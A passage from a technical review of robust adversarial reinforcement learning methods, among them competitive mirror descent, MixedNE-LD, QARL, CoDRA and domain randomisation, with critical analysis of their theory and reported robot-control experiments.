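Yu and colleagues let both players anticipate each other. At every iteration, the program builds a simplified local game from the two gradients and the mixed derivative, adds a penalty for large steps, and moves both players to that game's Nash equilibrium. Without constraints and with equal step sizes, the protagonist's step is

Δθ = η (I + η² J_θφ J_φθ)⁻¹ (J_θ − η J_θφ J_φ),

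and the adversary's is

Δφ = −η (I + η² J_φθ J_θφ)⁻¹ (J_φ + η J_φθ J_θ).

Yu and colleagues write the game in terms of costs, so their signs differ. Their printed algorithm also subtracts the protagonist's step, but the formula for that step already includes the minus sign, so following the formulas is safer.

The matrices in brackets always have an inverse, so this rule needs no damping, and it never uses J_φφ. On the bracing game, it divides the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²) at every step, so it converges for any step size, while extragradient diverges once η exceeds 1. However, each update requires the noisy mixed derivative and the solution of a linear system for each player. Conjugate gradient can again solve these systems without building the matrices.

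The "mirror" part handles constraints. A suitable measure of distance keeps the parameters inside their allowed set. For more complicated constraints, one player controls a multiplier that penalises the other for violations. In the paper's example, the constraint is that Q − LᵀR_wL must be positive semidefinite.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a linear system with a position and a velocity, estimating the gradients from 15-step trajectories. Projected gradient ascent-descent and a nested version both diverged at step sizes above 10⁻⁵. Competitive mirror descent remained stable at larger steps and needed fewer iterations. They compared iteration counts rather than computing time, and the paper gives the nested method's inner loop as 50 steps in the text but 10 in a caption. The result fits the theory, but such a small linear system is weak evidence of how the method would behave with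 neural networks and learned critics.

### Langevin noise

Kamalaruban and colleagues take another approach. Their method, MixedNE-LD, starts from a game in which each player chooses a probability distribution over policies:

max over p, min over q, of E[ J(θ, φ) ], with θ drawn from p and φ from q.

This objective is linear in each distribution, which removes the awkward shape that J has as a function of the parameters. To draw policies from these distributions, the program uses Langevin dynamics, which is gradient training with added Gaussian noise:

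θ_{k+1} = θ_k + η J_θ(θ_k, φ) + ε√(2η) ξ

φ_{k+1} = φ_k − η J_φ(θ, φ_k) + ε√(2η) ξ′.

Here ξ and ξ′ are fresh random vectors and ε sets the amount of noise. During an inner loop of K steps, each player trains against the parameters the other had at the start of the loop. The program keeps a running average of each player's parameters and then moves the parameters most of the way to that average.

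The method outputs a single pair of policies, not a distribution over policies. This matters in games where the protagonist needs to randomise, because averaging the weights of a network that braces left and one that braces right does not necessarily produce a network that chooses between the two at random. Kamalaruban and colleagues say they aim for more stable training, not a better solution concept.

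Their theorem states that, starting from a bad stationary point of J = θ²φ² − θφ, where θφ = 0.5, two noisy steps lower the expected value of θφ. They interpret this as moving closer to the equilibrium at (0, 0). But the noise also raises the expected squared distance from the equilibrium, θ² + φ², and the gradient steps never reduce it. So the theorem shows that noise can move the players away from a bad point, but not that it brings them nearer to the equilibrium. In their simulations, the method did escape such points.

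The main experiments used the NR-MDP with an adversary strength of 0.1 on eight MuJoCo tasks, with 500,000 simulator steps and five seeds. The policies trained at standard mass and friction, and the tests varied both. The DDPG version of MixedNE-LD was more robust than gradient ascent-descent and Extra-Adam, and it worked on the inverted pendulum, where Tessler and colleagues had failed. Kamalaruban and colleagues also built a TD3 version, which outperformed ordinary SAC on every task except Walker.

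It is hard to attribute MixedNE-LD's results to its noise. The inner loop grows from 1 step to 15, and each inner step also trains the critic. If the program updates once per simulator step, MixedNE-LD's critic gets about nine times as many updates as the baselines' critics. The noise shrinks to 1 per cent of its initial level after about 92,000 updates, when the inner loop is still two steps long, so for most of the run the method is essentially gradient training with averaging and a long inner loop. MixedNE-LD was also tuned over 24 combinations of exploration settings, compared with six for each DDPG baseline.

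A further experiment removes some of these differences but also removes the adversary. Ordinary DDPG with noisy actor updates and a single inner step was competitive with the full method and required no extra computation. This suggests that the policies' robustness may have little to do with solving the game.

In 2026, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* reran MixedNE-LD on top of SAC, where it averaged lower than plain RARL in all four tasks. Three of the gaps are small relative to the spread over five seeds, but on cart-pole balancing MixedNE-LD averaged 238 and RARL averaged 498.

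### Which to try first

Published learning rates for deep networks are often near 0.0001, far below the 0.1 used in the worked examples. Lowering the rate this much has very different effects on the update rules. The table gives the number of steps each rule needs to halve the distance from the equilibrium on J = θφ.

| Update rule | Extra work per step | η = 0.1 | η = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
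| Plain simultaneous | None | Never | Never |
| Extragradient | A second gradient for each player | 139 | 139 million |
| Optimistic | Storing the last gradient | 137 | 139 million |
| Competitive mirror descent, no constraints | A linear system for each player | 139 | 139 million |
| Plain simultaneous, entropy weight 0.1 | Almost none | 139 | 69,000 |
| Stackelberg gradient, λ = 1 | A linear system for the protagonist | 15 | 14,000 |

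One-step lookahead rules such as extragradient and competitive mirror descent add a pull toward the equilibrium that is proportional to the learning rate η, so they barely affect the circling when η is small. The entropy bonus and the Stackelberg gradient add a pull that does not shrink with η. The exact numbers from this game won't apply to real policies, because those may rotate much faster and optimisers such as Adam rescale the steps. Still, extragradient and competitive mirror descent seem worth the extra computation only if they allow a much larger learning rate.

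For a deep actor-critic program, a reasonable starting point is to alternate single updates of the two players, with an entropy bonus for both. If the grid of saved policies shows cycling, the easiest change to try is a lower limit on the two entropy weights, so that automatic tuning can't remove the bonus. If the adversary is too weak, doubling its learning rate takes less compute to test than an inner loop, provided the critic can still track the adversary's changes. The next option is the Stackelberg gradient, ideally with small networks and a smooth critic.

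None of these update rules will help much if the adversary has made the task impossible. In that case, the first change should be to the adversary's allowed actions or its reward. RRL-Stack's oracle is one way to do this, and it also works with ordinary policy gradients.

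## Restraining the adversary during training

Several methods weaken the adversary instead of changing the update rule. Some limit its strength until the protagonist has improved enough to compete, and others reduce the adversary's reward for strong pushes.

### Raising the strength over time

The simplest schedule starts with a disturbance bound of zero and raises it. Sheng, Zhai and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as curriculum adversarial training (CAT). In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), Reddi, Tölle and colleagues ran CAT for 200 training iterations. The adversary had no force for the first 40 iterations, its maximum force grew linearly until iteration 160, and it stayed at full force for the last 40. Instead of training a neural network as the adversary, CAT finds each harmful action by up to 25 steps of gradient descent and applies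 it through the protagonist's own motors.

A fixed schedule does not adjust to the protagonist's performance. Reddi and colleagues therefore also tried Force Curriculum, which raises the maximum force while the protagonist's return is above a threshold and otherwise holds or lowers it. On the Hopper-Hop task the threshold was 5 out of a possible 500, so the method stops raising the force only when the protagonist fails almost completely.

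Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, adjust the strength continually. Their method, A2P, varies the adversary's share ε of the blended action in an NR-MDP. With a fixed ε of 0.2, returns in the training environment fell sharply on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while an ε of 0.01 preserved them. When the masses changed, the policies trained at 0.2 usually kept more of their return. A2P tries to avoid this trade-off by starting at ε = 0.1 and applying

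ε ← ε + c · sign(d̄ − d) · σ(|d̄ − d|),

where d is the distance between the two players' actions, d̄ is its moving average and c is a learning rate.

The formula does not include the return, although Liu and colleagues describe this as adapting to the protagonist's performance. The distance between two motor commands is a poor substitute for the return, since very different commands can have nearly the same effect while a hopping robot is in mid-air. The direction of the update is also unclear, because Liu and colleagues write that they weaken the attack when the adversary's action is close to the protagonist's, but the formula strengthens it when d falls below its average. If σ is the usual logistic function, every update changes ε by at least c/2, however little the distance has changed.

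A2P outperformed both SAC and a fixed ε on all four MuJoCo tasks tested, with five seeds and 121 combinations of mass and friction per task. An ablation with randomly chosen ε did worse. However, one sensitivity test raises doubts about the cause of this improvement. The moving average gives its old value a weight β and starts at zero. With β = 1 it stays at zero, so the formula keeps lowering ε until the adversary has no influence. On Hopper, this setting scored 2,972 ± 537, compared with 3,043 ± 477 for the recommended β = 0.5. If the code follows the printed formula, switching the adversary off made almost no difference on that task. A log of ε would show whether the adversary was in fact switched off.

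### Limiting the adversary's rationality

Reddi and colleagues' main method, quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), leaves the force limit alone and makes the adversary choose its pushes badly at first. It does so through the entropy bonuses of SAC. With a weight β_P for the protagonist and β_A for the adversary, the game becomes

max over π, min over μ, of J + β_P H(π) − β_A H(μ),

where H is the entropy of a policy. At the solution,

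π(a | s) ∝ exp( Q_P(s, a) / β_P ) and μ(w | s) ∝ exp( −Q_A(s, w) / β_A ).

Here Q_P(s, a) is the value of the protagonist's action a when the adversary follows μ. Q_A(s, w) is the protagonist's return when the adversary plays w and the protagonist follows π. A pair of policies that satisfies both conditions is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player favours better actions without always choosing the best one. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the concept in 1995. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also uses it to smooth the players' responses, and recovers the Nash equilibrium as the smoothing vanishes.

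For example, suppose the adversary chooses between two pushes, and one lowers the return by 2 more than the other. It picks the more harmful push 55 per cent of the time at β_A = 10, 88 per cent of the time at β_A = 1, and almost always at β_A = 0.1. The entropy weight β_A is also called the temperature, and QARL lowers it during training.

The program draws β_A from a gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers, and gives the drawn value to both policies as an input. It then moves this distribution towards a target close to zero, while keeping the expected return above the same kind of threshold as in Force Curriculum and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions at or below 0.5. Reddi and colleagues found that when the divergence limit was too small, the adversary had not become rational by the end of training, and when it was too large, the adversary's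 behaviour changed faster than the protagonist could adapt.

Reddi and colleagues describe the starting adversary as completely irrational, but their printed settings give β_A an average of only 0.05 at the start and 0.001 at the end. At 0.05, an adversary in equilibrium choosing between two pushes picks the more harmful one 98 per cent of the time, even if it does just 0.2 more harm. Early training may therefore be gentle mainly because the adversary has not learned much yet. The schedule can also finish quickly, since the distribution can reach its target in about 13 updates if the return never drops below the threshold.

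Reddi and colleagues compared the methods on 15 tasks with ten seeds each. In the table, performance is the return against a newly trained adversary, and robustness is the return under changed physical parameters with no adversary. Both are relative to SAC.

| Method | Performance | Robustness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
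| Force Curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

It is unclear whether SAC also faced a new adversary in the performance test. If it did, most of the adversarially trained policies did worse against an adversary than policies trained without one. Either way, the CAT and MixedNE-LD policies were at a disadvantage, because they had trained against tampering with their motor commands rather than pushes on the body.

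QARL's lead over Force Curriculum is more informative, since both use the same automatic schedule. It suggests that the protagonist learns more when training limits how well the adversary chooses its forces than when it limits how large those forces can be. But Force Curriculum clips the adversary's action after its network has chosen it, and the printed algorithm shows no clipping in the network's update. If the code doesn't clip there either, the update relies on the critic's estimates for forces that never appear in its training data.

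In another test, a four-legged robot had to cross a windy part of a maze. The QARL policy anchored one leg to the ground while moving the others, and it withstood wind four times as strong as in training. The RARL policy failed to solve the task.

Later comparisons were less favourable. *UACER* and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* report similar scores for QARL and RARL on most tasks. Cooling the adversary may also let cycling return as β_A approaches zero, because the entropy bonus helps pull the players towards equilibrium.

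### Charging the adversary for its pushes

A penalty on the disturbance, as in H-infinity control, discourages the adversary from applying a larger disturbance than necessary. In *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019), the adversary maximises the cost minus η²‖w‖, where w is the disturbance and η is a fixed weight. The adversary can still overwhelm the protagonist if η is too small, and it does nothing if η is too large.

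Lee and Lee adjust the weight during training. They subtract η²‖w‖² from the cost at each step, keep a running estimate J of the resulting total, and apply

η ← η + α_η J,

where α_η is a small step size. A positive J means that the total cost exceeds η² times the total squared disturbance, so the penalty rises. A negative J means that the protagonist is coping, so the penalty falls and the adversary can push harder. The rule thus works as a schedule that depends on the protagonist's progress.

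The rule needs a lower limit of zero on η, which the printed algorithm lacks. In Lee and Lee's quadrotor task, staying in the air adds a constant negative cost at every step, so J can remain negative even under strong wind. The rule then drives η below zero, and the penalty starts to grow again because it depends on η². Both players also share the penalised objective, so the protagonist has an incentive to benefit from the adversary's penalty, as in the linear example.

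Lee and Lee's controller had the lowest total cost at every wind speed. With wind of up to 20 m/s on the first test path, its cost was −5.04, compared with 0.18 for both DDPG and SAC. But the baselines had trained only with random wind of up to 5 m/s, because stronger random wind kept them from learning a reasonable policy. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of the adversary from the benefit of training in stronger wind. In wind of up to 5 m/s, DDPG stayed closer to the target than Lee and Lee's controller did, with an average error of 0.13 m compared with 0.17 m.

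### Limiting how far a push can spread

Zhai and colleagues take a different idea from control theory, the dissipation inequality. Let F(s) ≥ 0 measure how much "energy" disturbances have stored in the system. The requirement is

E[F(s′)] − F(s) ≤ ½ ( λ²‖w‖ − ‖z‖ ),

where z is an output that should stay small and λ limits how much the system amplifies disturbances. Summing this over an episode cancels all the F terms except the first and last, which leaves

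Σ‖z‖ ≤ λ² Σ‖w‖ + 2F(s₀)

on average. The total output can therefore grow only in proportion to the total disturbance. Their method, DICARL, trains a network to represent F and subtracts a penalty from both players' objectives when a transition breaks the inequality.

Zhai and colleagues' theory does not apply to their program. They use the reward as z, which makes sense if the reward measures an error but not if it measures running speed. Their theorem also requires F to lie between two positive multiples of the reward, but the program trains F to predict the advantage, which is often negative.

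A larger ‖w‖ makes the inequality easier to satisfy, so this part of the penalty rewards stronger pushes. Any restraint has to come from F(s′), which depends on the push only through the next state. Anyone implementing DICARL should also check on a batch of data that the penalty weakens the adversary.

The experimental results are nevertheless good. Zhai and colleagues built all the methods on PPO, trained with seven seeds and tested 100 combinations of two body masses. They counted a combination as a success if the policy failed in fewer than 2 per cent of episodes. On Hopper, DICARL succeeded on 38 per cent of the combinations and RARL on 20 per cent. DICARL led by 3 to 5 percentage points on the other three tasks. When they raised the maximum force on the two pendulum tasks, RARL eventually collapsed, while DICARL tolerated stronger adversaries.

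The policy also flew a real quadrotor without further training. It tracked pitch and roll more accurately than a conventional PID controller, and yaw less accurately. This shows that the policy transfers to hardware, but not that the constraint was responsible.

A penalty on sampled transitions cannot guarantee that the inequality holds elsewhere. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) instead defines the property on bounded sets of states and disturbances, where a verification program can check it. The definition also requires the state to stay within its set, since the inequality need not hold outside it.

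### CoDRA: cost per unit of disturbance

Lee and Lee's later method, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), needs no penalty weight. Their paper *Taming the Adversary* defines C as the expected discounted cost and D as the expected discounted sum of ‖w‖². The protagonist lowers the ratio C/D and the adversary raises it.

Taking the logarithm gives L = ln C − ln D. Since the gradient of ln C is the gradient of C divided by C, the two gradients are

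∇_θ L = ∇_θ C / C − ∇_θ D / D

∇_φ L = ∇_φ C / C − ∇_φ D / D.

The protagonist's parameters θ affect D only by changing which states the adversary encounters. Lee and Lee neglect this effect, which leaves ∇_θ C / C. The protagonist's update therefore has the same direction as in ordinary adversarial training and differs only in size. This difference matters little because they use the Adam optimiser, which rescales the steps. Dropping the term is also useful because the protagonist can no longer gain by provoking strong pushes that increase D.

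The adversary's gradient keeps both terms. If the adversary makes every push 1 per cent stronger, D rises by about 2 per cent, so the change benefits the adversary only if C rises by more than 2 per cent. A second critic estimates D. The program divides each gradient by 1 plus the absolute value of the critic's average prediction, which avoids division by very small numbers.

This restrains the adversary more than it may seem. Without the added 1, the ratio C/D grows without limit as the pushes shrink to nothing, because the robot always incurs some cost. With it, the adversary in effect maximises (C + 1)/(D + 1). An adversary that never pushes scores at least 1, so pushing can improve its score only if D is smaller than C. In the double-pendulum task below, the total cost is around 8 even when most episodes end in a fall, while one step at the maximum force of 5 adds about 25 to D. An adversary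 that fully optimised this objective would therefore rarely push hard. The paper's tables and figures don't show how hard the trained adversary pushed.

Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on a cart balancing a single pole and on one balancing a double pendulum. They built every method on DDPG and trained 20 seeds for 100,000 steps. The baselines were plain DDPG, domain randomisation, RARL, the PR-MDP and NR-MDP with α = 0.1, and DDPG with random forces. The tests applied a constant sideways force, or changed the masses without applying any force.

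In the table, lower costs are better and the ± values are standard deviations over seeds. The last column gives the difference between the two mean costs in standard errors. A negative value means CoDRA had the lower mean cost, and values beyond about ±2 are statistically significant.

| Test | CoDRA | Baseline with the lowest cost | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double pendulum, no force | 0.08 ± 0.09 | Random forces, 0.91 ± 0.90 | −4.1 |
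| Double pendulum, force 2 | 0.62 ± 0.11 | Random forces, 2.54 ± 1.45 | −5.9 |
| Double pendulum, force 4 | 2.63 ± 0.74 | RARL, 5.13 ± 1.47 | −6.8 |
| Double pendulum, force 6 | 7.29 ± 1.20 | RARL, 8.01 ± 0.91 | −2.1 |
| Double pendulum, average over masses | 0.89 ± 0.71 | Random forces, 1.28 ± 1.16 | −1.3 |
| Double pendulum, light lower link and heavy upper link | 6.17 ± 4.07 | PR-MDP, 1.65 ± 1.74 | +4.6 |
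| Single pendulum, no force | 1.91 ± 3.92 | RARL, 0.59 ± 0.44 | +1.5 |
| Single pendulum, force 6 | 34.14 ± 22.84 | RARL, 28.48 ± 19.02 | +0.9 |
| Single pendulum, average over masses | 6.77 ± 7.49 | Domain randomisation, 3.17 ± 3.33 | +2.0 |

On the double pendulum, CoDRA has a large advantage at forces up to 4. Its policies never fell at forces up to 2 and fell in 8 per cent of episodes at force 4, while the baselines fell in 54 to 100 per cent of episodes in the six-method comparison without random forces. CoDRA also had the lowest cost in eight of the nine mass combinations. In the ninth, where the lower link had half its normal mass and the upper link had double, only RARL did worse than CoDRA among those six methods.

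CoDRA has no advantage on the single pendulum. Without a force, plain DDPG had a cost of 0.61, about the same as RARL's and a third of CoDRA's. The standard deviation of CoDRA's cost is twice the mean, so a few bad seeds probably account for much of the gap. Lee and Lee suggest that restraint helps most when an unrestrained adversary would do the most damage. This fits the results, since a fall ends the episode with a penalty only on the double pendulum, but two tasks are too few to establish the explanation.

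The comparison with RARL also changes both the adversary's objective and the update schedule. CoDRA updates both players throughout training, while RARL alternates between them in blocks of ten episodes, so RARL's protagonist learns during only about half of the run. Comparing CoDRA with an adversary that has the ordinary objective but follows CoDRA's schedule would better isolate the effect of the objective.

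The random-force baseline tests whether the adversary needs to learn at all. It applied a random force with a standard deviation of 3 to the same part of the pendulum at every step. On the double pendulum, this was the best baseline at forces up to 2 and in eight of the nine mass combinations, but CoDRA had a lower cost in all these tests. On the single pendulum, random forces gave a lower cost than CoDRA without a test force (1.45 against 1.91) but a higher one in the worst mass combination (39.23 against 16.67). If CoDRA's adversary does push gently, random forces this strong are not a fair substitute. A run with random forces of the same average size as the adversary's would show how much the learning contributes.

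### Is the protection still worst-case?

Weakening the adversary seems to defeat the purpose of training against one, because a protagonist trained only against restricted or badly chosen pushes may fail against the most harmful push within the bound.

CAT and QARL largely avoid this problem because they restrain the adversary only temporarily and are meant to finish training with it at full strength. Reddi and colleagues also tested their policies against newly trained adversaries. A quadratic penalty keeps a worst-case objective but changes the set of disturbances it covers. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) shows that, in linear systems with quadratic costs, limiting the adversary's total squared disturbance is equivalent to applying a quadratic penalty of the right weight. The controller is then prepared for the worst disturbance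 of a given total size. The equivalence relies on the problem's quadratic form, so it need not hold for neural networks.

CoDRA offers no such protection. Lee and Lee acknowledge that C/D describes one pair of policies, not the worst case over all disturbances, and provides no formal guarantee. They describe their constant-force test as a held-out disturbance, not a worst-case test. RACER's risk term and the weight α in Huang and colleagues' RRL-Stack also give up some worst-case protection so that the protagonist has a task it can learn from.

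The best argument for restraining the adversary is that unrestrained training also often fails to protect against the worst case. In Zhai and colleagues' pendulum experiments, a stronger adversary produced a less robust protagonist. A protagonist that never learns to balance has a poor worst-case return whatever objective it trained on. Whether restraining the adversary improves the worst case is therefore an empirical question. Testing the protagonist against a newly trained adversary, with the full disturbance bound and no penalty, can answer it.

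### Choosing a restraint

Restraining the adversary is worth trying only if ordinary adversarial training fails at a disturbance bound the protagonist should be able to handle. On an easy task such as the single pendulum, it may only add settings to tune.

With SAC, the easiest option is to start the adversary's entropy weight high and lower it as the protagonist improves. The evidence for QARL is mixed, but this takes little extra code and keeps the full disturbance bound. With DDPG or PPO, gradually increasing the bound is just as simple, although both force schedules did worse than RARL against new adversaries in Reddi and colleagues' tests. Either schedule should reach full strength well before training ends, to give the protagonist time to train against the adversary it is meant to withstand. The threshold for continuing should also be higher than Reddi and colleagues' 5 out of 500,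 and one option is the acceptable return used to choose the first bound.

CoDRA is a reasonable choice for balancing tasks in which a fall ends the episode, if every step has a non-negative cost. It does not work directly with rewards that can make C negative, because the logarithm is then undefined. A quadratic penalty suits an engineer who can state how much error is acceptable for a given amount of disturbance. DICARL's results justify a trial, but only after the engineer has checked the sign of its penalty. A2P is harder to recommend until someone shows that its adversary remains active.

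With any of these methods, the program should log the average size of the adversary's pushes so that a second run can use random pushes of that size as a simple control. If the second run produces an equally robust policy, the learned adversary is unnecessary.

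## Other ways to train for robustness

Random pushes are the simplest alternative to training a protagonist and an adversary together. Other methods randomise the physics, compute each disturbance from gradients as needed, or train adversaries in a different way.

### Random physics and random forces

Domain randomisation draws new physical parameters ξ, such as masses and friction coefficients, at the start of every episode. The policy maximises its average return over the draws:

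max over θ of E_ξ[ J(θ; ξ) ].

Domain randomization protects against errors that the engineer can list, and adds little overhead beyond the longer training that a more varied task may need. Only one policy learns, so training can't cycle between two learners, but it can still settle on a bad policy. Vinitsky and colleagues trained a PPO policy on HalfCheetah with torso mass scaled by 0.5 to 1.5 and friction by 0.1 to 0.9. Tested across the same ranges, it averaged 3,864 over ten seeds, while a policy trained only at the standard values averaged 5,659.

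Vinitsky and colleagues explain that the policy learned to favour low friction at the expense of everything else. But maximising an average can't alone cause this, because the ordinary policy does better on the same average that domain randomisation maximises. The optimiser must have failed to find a better policy, which Vinitsky and colleagues also give as part of the explanation. When friction varied from 0.5 to 1.5 instead, domain randomisation produced the most robust policy.

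Maximising the average return can also favour a policy that fails in some conditions. A policy that earns 100 on nine floors out of ten and nothing on the tenth averages 90, so it beats one that earns 85 on every floor. EPOpt, one of the methods reviewed in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), maximises the average over only the worst cases. If those are the worst tenth, the first policy scores 0 and the second scores 85.

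Newer work has largely moved away from fixed, wide ranges. Automatic domain randomisation widens the ranges as the policy improves, and SimOpt adjusts them until simulated runs match real ones. The same review describes a four-legged robot for which randomised dynamics were not enough. Its engineers first had to improve their model of the motors, then randomised only the remaining uncertainty. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) studies policies that receive an estimate of the current parameters, so they don't need one compromise behaviour for every robot. It also cites evidence that randomising a camera's position helps transfer but that too much randomisation hurts it. For camera-guided robot arms, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) got the best real-world results by randomising all five of its visual and spatial factors together.

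According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), every known bound on the gap between simulation and reality under domain randomisation assumes, at a minimum, that the set of actions is finite, but motor commands are usually continuous.

Random forces work in the same way. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), for example, gives a simulated humanoid a random impulse every five seconds. The duration of the pushes has a large effect. Take a system x_{t+1} = 0.95x_t + w_t, with pushes of size 1. A constant push moves the state to 20. If the sign is random at each step, the pushes mostly cancel, and the state has a standard deviation of only 3.2. A randomly chosen push that lasts 50 steps moves the state from zero to about 18. Varying the duration therefore makes random forces a much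 better substitute for an adversary, with no extra computation.

### Entropy instead of an adversary

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that an entropy bonus like SAC's has the same effect as an adversary that changes the rewards. The idea is easiest to see with one state and a bonus weight β. Let the adversary see the policy and then replace each reward r(a) with r̃(a), subject to

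log Σ_a exp( (r(a) − r̃(a)) / β ) ≤ ε.

The lowest expected reward it can leave the policy π is

E_π[r] + βH(π) − βε,

where H is the entropy. The last term is the same for every policy, so the policy with the best worst case is exactly the maximum-entropy policy. A larger β allows larger changes to the rewards.

Suppose two actions give rewards of 2 and 1, with β = 1 and ε = log 2, the smallest ε for which the adversary's possible choices include the original rewards. The maximum-entropy policy picks the better action 73 per cent of the time and is guaranteed an expected reward of at least 1.62. A policy that always picks the better action is guaranteed only 1.31, because the adversary can use its whole budget to lower that action's reward.

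This result requires the right reward function. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) showed that, for any set of possible rewards, some reward makes the maximum-entropy policy the robust one. But that reward is the logarithm of the robust policy, so finding it requires solving the robust problem.

Changes to the physics are harder to cover. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem for these requires positive rewards, and the policy must train on a more pessimistic reward,

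(1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′ | s, a),

where T is the length of the episode. The second term is the randomness of the next state, which the learner may have no way to calculate. They stress that the policy is not guaranteed to be robust on the reward it actually trains on.

The printed bound is also missing a term. In a one-step task with a reward of 1, two equally likely actions and two equally likely next states, the formula gives a lower bound of 4 on a quantity that is 1.69 under any dynamics. Subtracting ε, the size of the adversary's budget, inside the exponential corrects this. The correction matters because Eysenbach and Levine recommend more entropy to enlarge the set of disturbances covered, and a larger set also lowers the return that the corrected bound guarantees.

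Their experiments are more persuasive. A robot arm learned to insert a peg, and an optimiser then searched for the worst displacement of the hole. The ordinary and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded nearly every time for small displacements. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, because it had learned several routes to the hole. Both failed at larger displacements. In a pushing task, only the policy with the largest entropy weight worked when the puck was displaced by a large amount. In tests with changed masses, run over five seeds, the method with a large entropy weight was at least competitive with the action-robust methods PR-MDP and NR-MDP.

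SAC with a large, fixed entropy weight is therefore an easy-to-run baseline for any adversarial method, and it is as stable to train as SAC itself.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process represents uncertain physics as a set P of possible transition models. The policy maximises its return under the worst of them:

max over π, min over p in P, of J(π, p).

Much of the theory assumes that nature can pick the worst model separately for every state and action, a property called rectangularity. The Bellman equation then keeps a simple form:

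V(s) = max over a, min over p, of [ r(s, a) + γ E_p V(s′) ].

Rectangular sets lead to excessive caution. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step until it falls, and its steps alternate between pushing off and landing. On a slippery floor, the chance of falling is 2 per cent when it pushes off and 0.1 per cent when it lands. On a sticky floor, these chances are reversed. Its return at γ = 0.99 is about 49 on either floor. A rectangular set allows the floor to change between steps, so in the worst case the chance of falling is 2 per cent at every step and the return is 34.

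*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) solves the problem with two loops. At each iteration t,

1. the inner loop finds a model under which the current policy does almost as badly as possible, to within a tolerance ε_t;
2. the outer loop takes one policy gradient step under that model and projects the result back onto valid probabilities;
3. the tolerance shrinks by at least the factor γ.

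The policy converges to a global optimum even though the objective's shape makes it hard to optimise. As in the double loop for linear systems, training is stable because the method solves the adversary's problem before every protagonist step, with increasing accuracy. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) generalises the outer step to mirror descent and extends the guarantee to softmax policies, so it is the version to start from.

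Versions that use deep neural networks lose the guarantee. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested one version, robust natural actor-critic, on simulated robots with altered bodies. With stiffer foot joints, Walker kept 97 per cent of its reward. Restricting the range of HalfCheetah's back actuator reduced the reward from 5,569 to 1,143 for the better of two versions.

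### One gradient step through the critic

M3DDPG, a 2019 extension of the multi-agent method by Lowe and colleagues, has no separate network for a worst-case adversary. It takes the other players' current actions w and moves them one step in the direction that lowers the critic's prediction,

w̃ = w − c ∇_w Q(s, a, w),

and then trains the critic and the actor as if the others had played w̃.

In the earlier toy problem, Q = −a² + aw + w² with a = 1 and w = 0.5, a step of c = 0.1 moves w to 0.3 and lowers Q from −0.25 to −0.61. The worst w is −0.5, where Q is −1.25, so one step does about a third of the possible damage. The step requires one extra gradient of the critic. Since the method computes the disturbance afresh each time, there is no worst-case adversary whose parameters could circle. But the step depends entirely on the critic's slope, and it can't reach a more harmful disturbance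 if Q rises before it falls along the way.

The disturbance can also change at every time step, which is probably why M3DDPG did so badly on the pendulum with a constant but unknown pole mass.

### Penalising sensitivity to observations

A faulty sensor changes the policy's observations but not the robot's true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalised this as the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). The adversary replaces the observation s with an ŝ within a small distance of it, and the policy acts on ŝ. They proved that the best policy may need to randomise, and that in some cases no policy based only on the current observation is best in every state.

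They also bound the damage. The largest loss in value is at most

2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] R_max D,

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value and D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions at s and at ŝ. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of D is about 19,800. The loss can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.5 per cent. It motivates a penalty on sensitive policies more than it certifies a trained one.

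For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and a fixed covariance matrix Σ, the penalty in each state is

½ max over ŝ of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

Ordinary gradient ascent can't start the search for ŝ at s, because the gradient there is zero. Zhang and colleagues use either noisy gradient steps or a convex relaxation, which computes an upper bound on how far the network's output can move. Both methods add computation to every policy update but require no extra simulation.

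The penalty worked best on Humanoid. Ordinary PPO earned 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. The penalised policy, trained with noisy gradient steps, earned 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest. When training instead corrupted the observations during half of the steps, the policy earned only 234 even without an attack. But making a policy smoother can also make it slower. On HalfCheetah, penalised PPO earned about half as much as ordinary PPO without an attack.

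*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) applies a similar penalty to teams of cooperating policies, in a method called ERNIE. Its explanation for unstable training is that several policies are already changing at once, and the jagged landscape of the penalty makes this worse. ERNIE therefore makes the policy the leader of a Stackelberg game. Let R(θ, δ) be the penalty and δ(θ) the perturbation that a few gradient steps produce. The policy then follows

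∂R/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∂R/∂δ,
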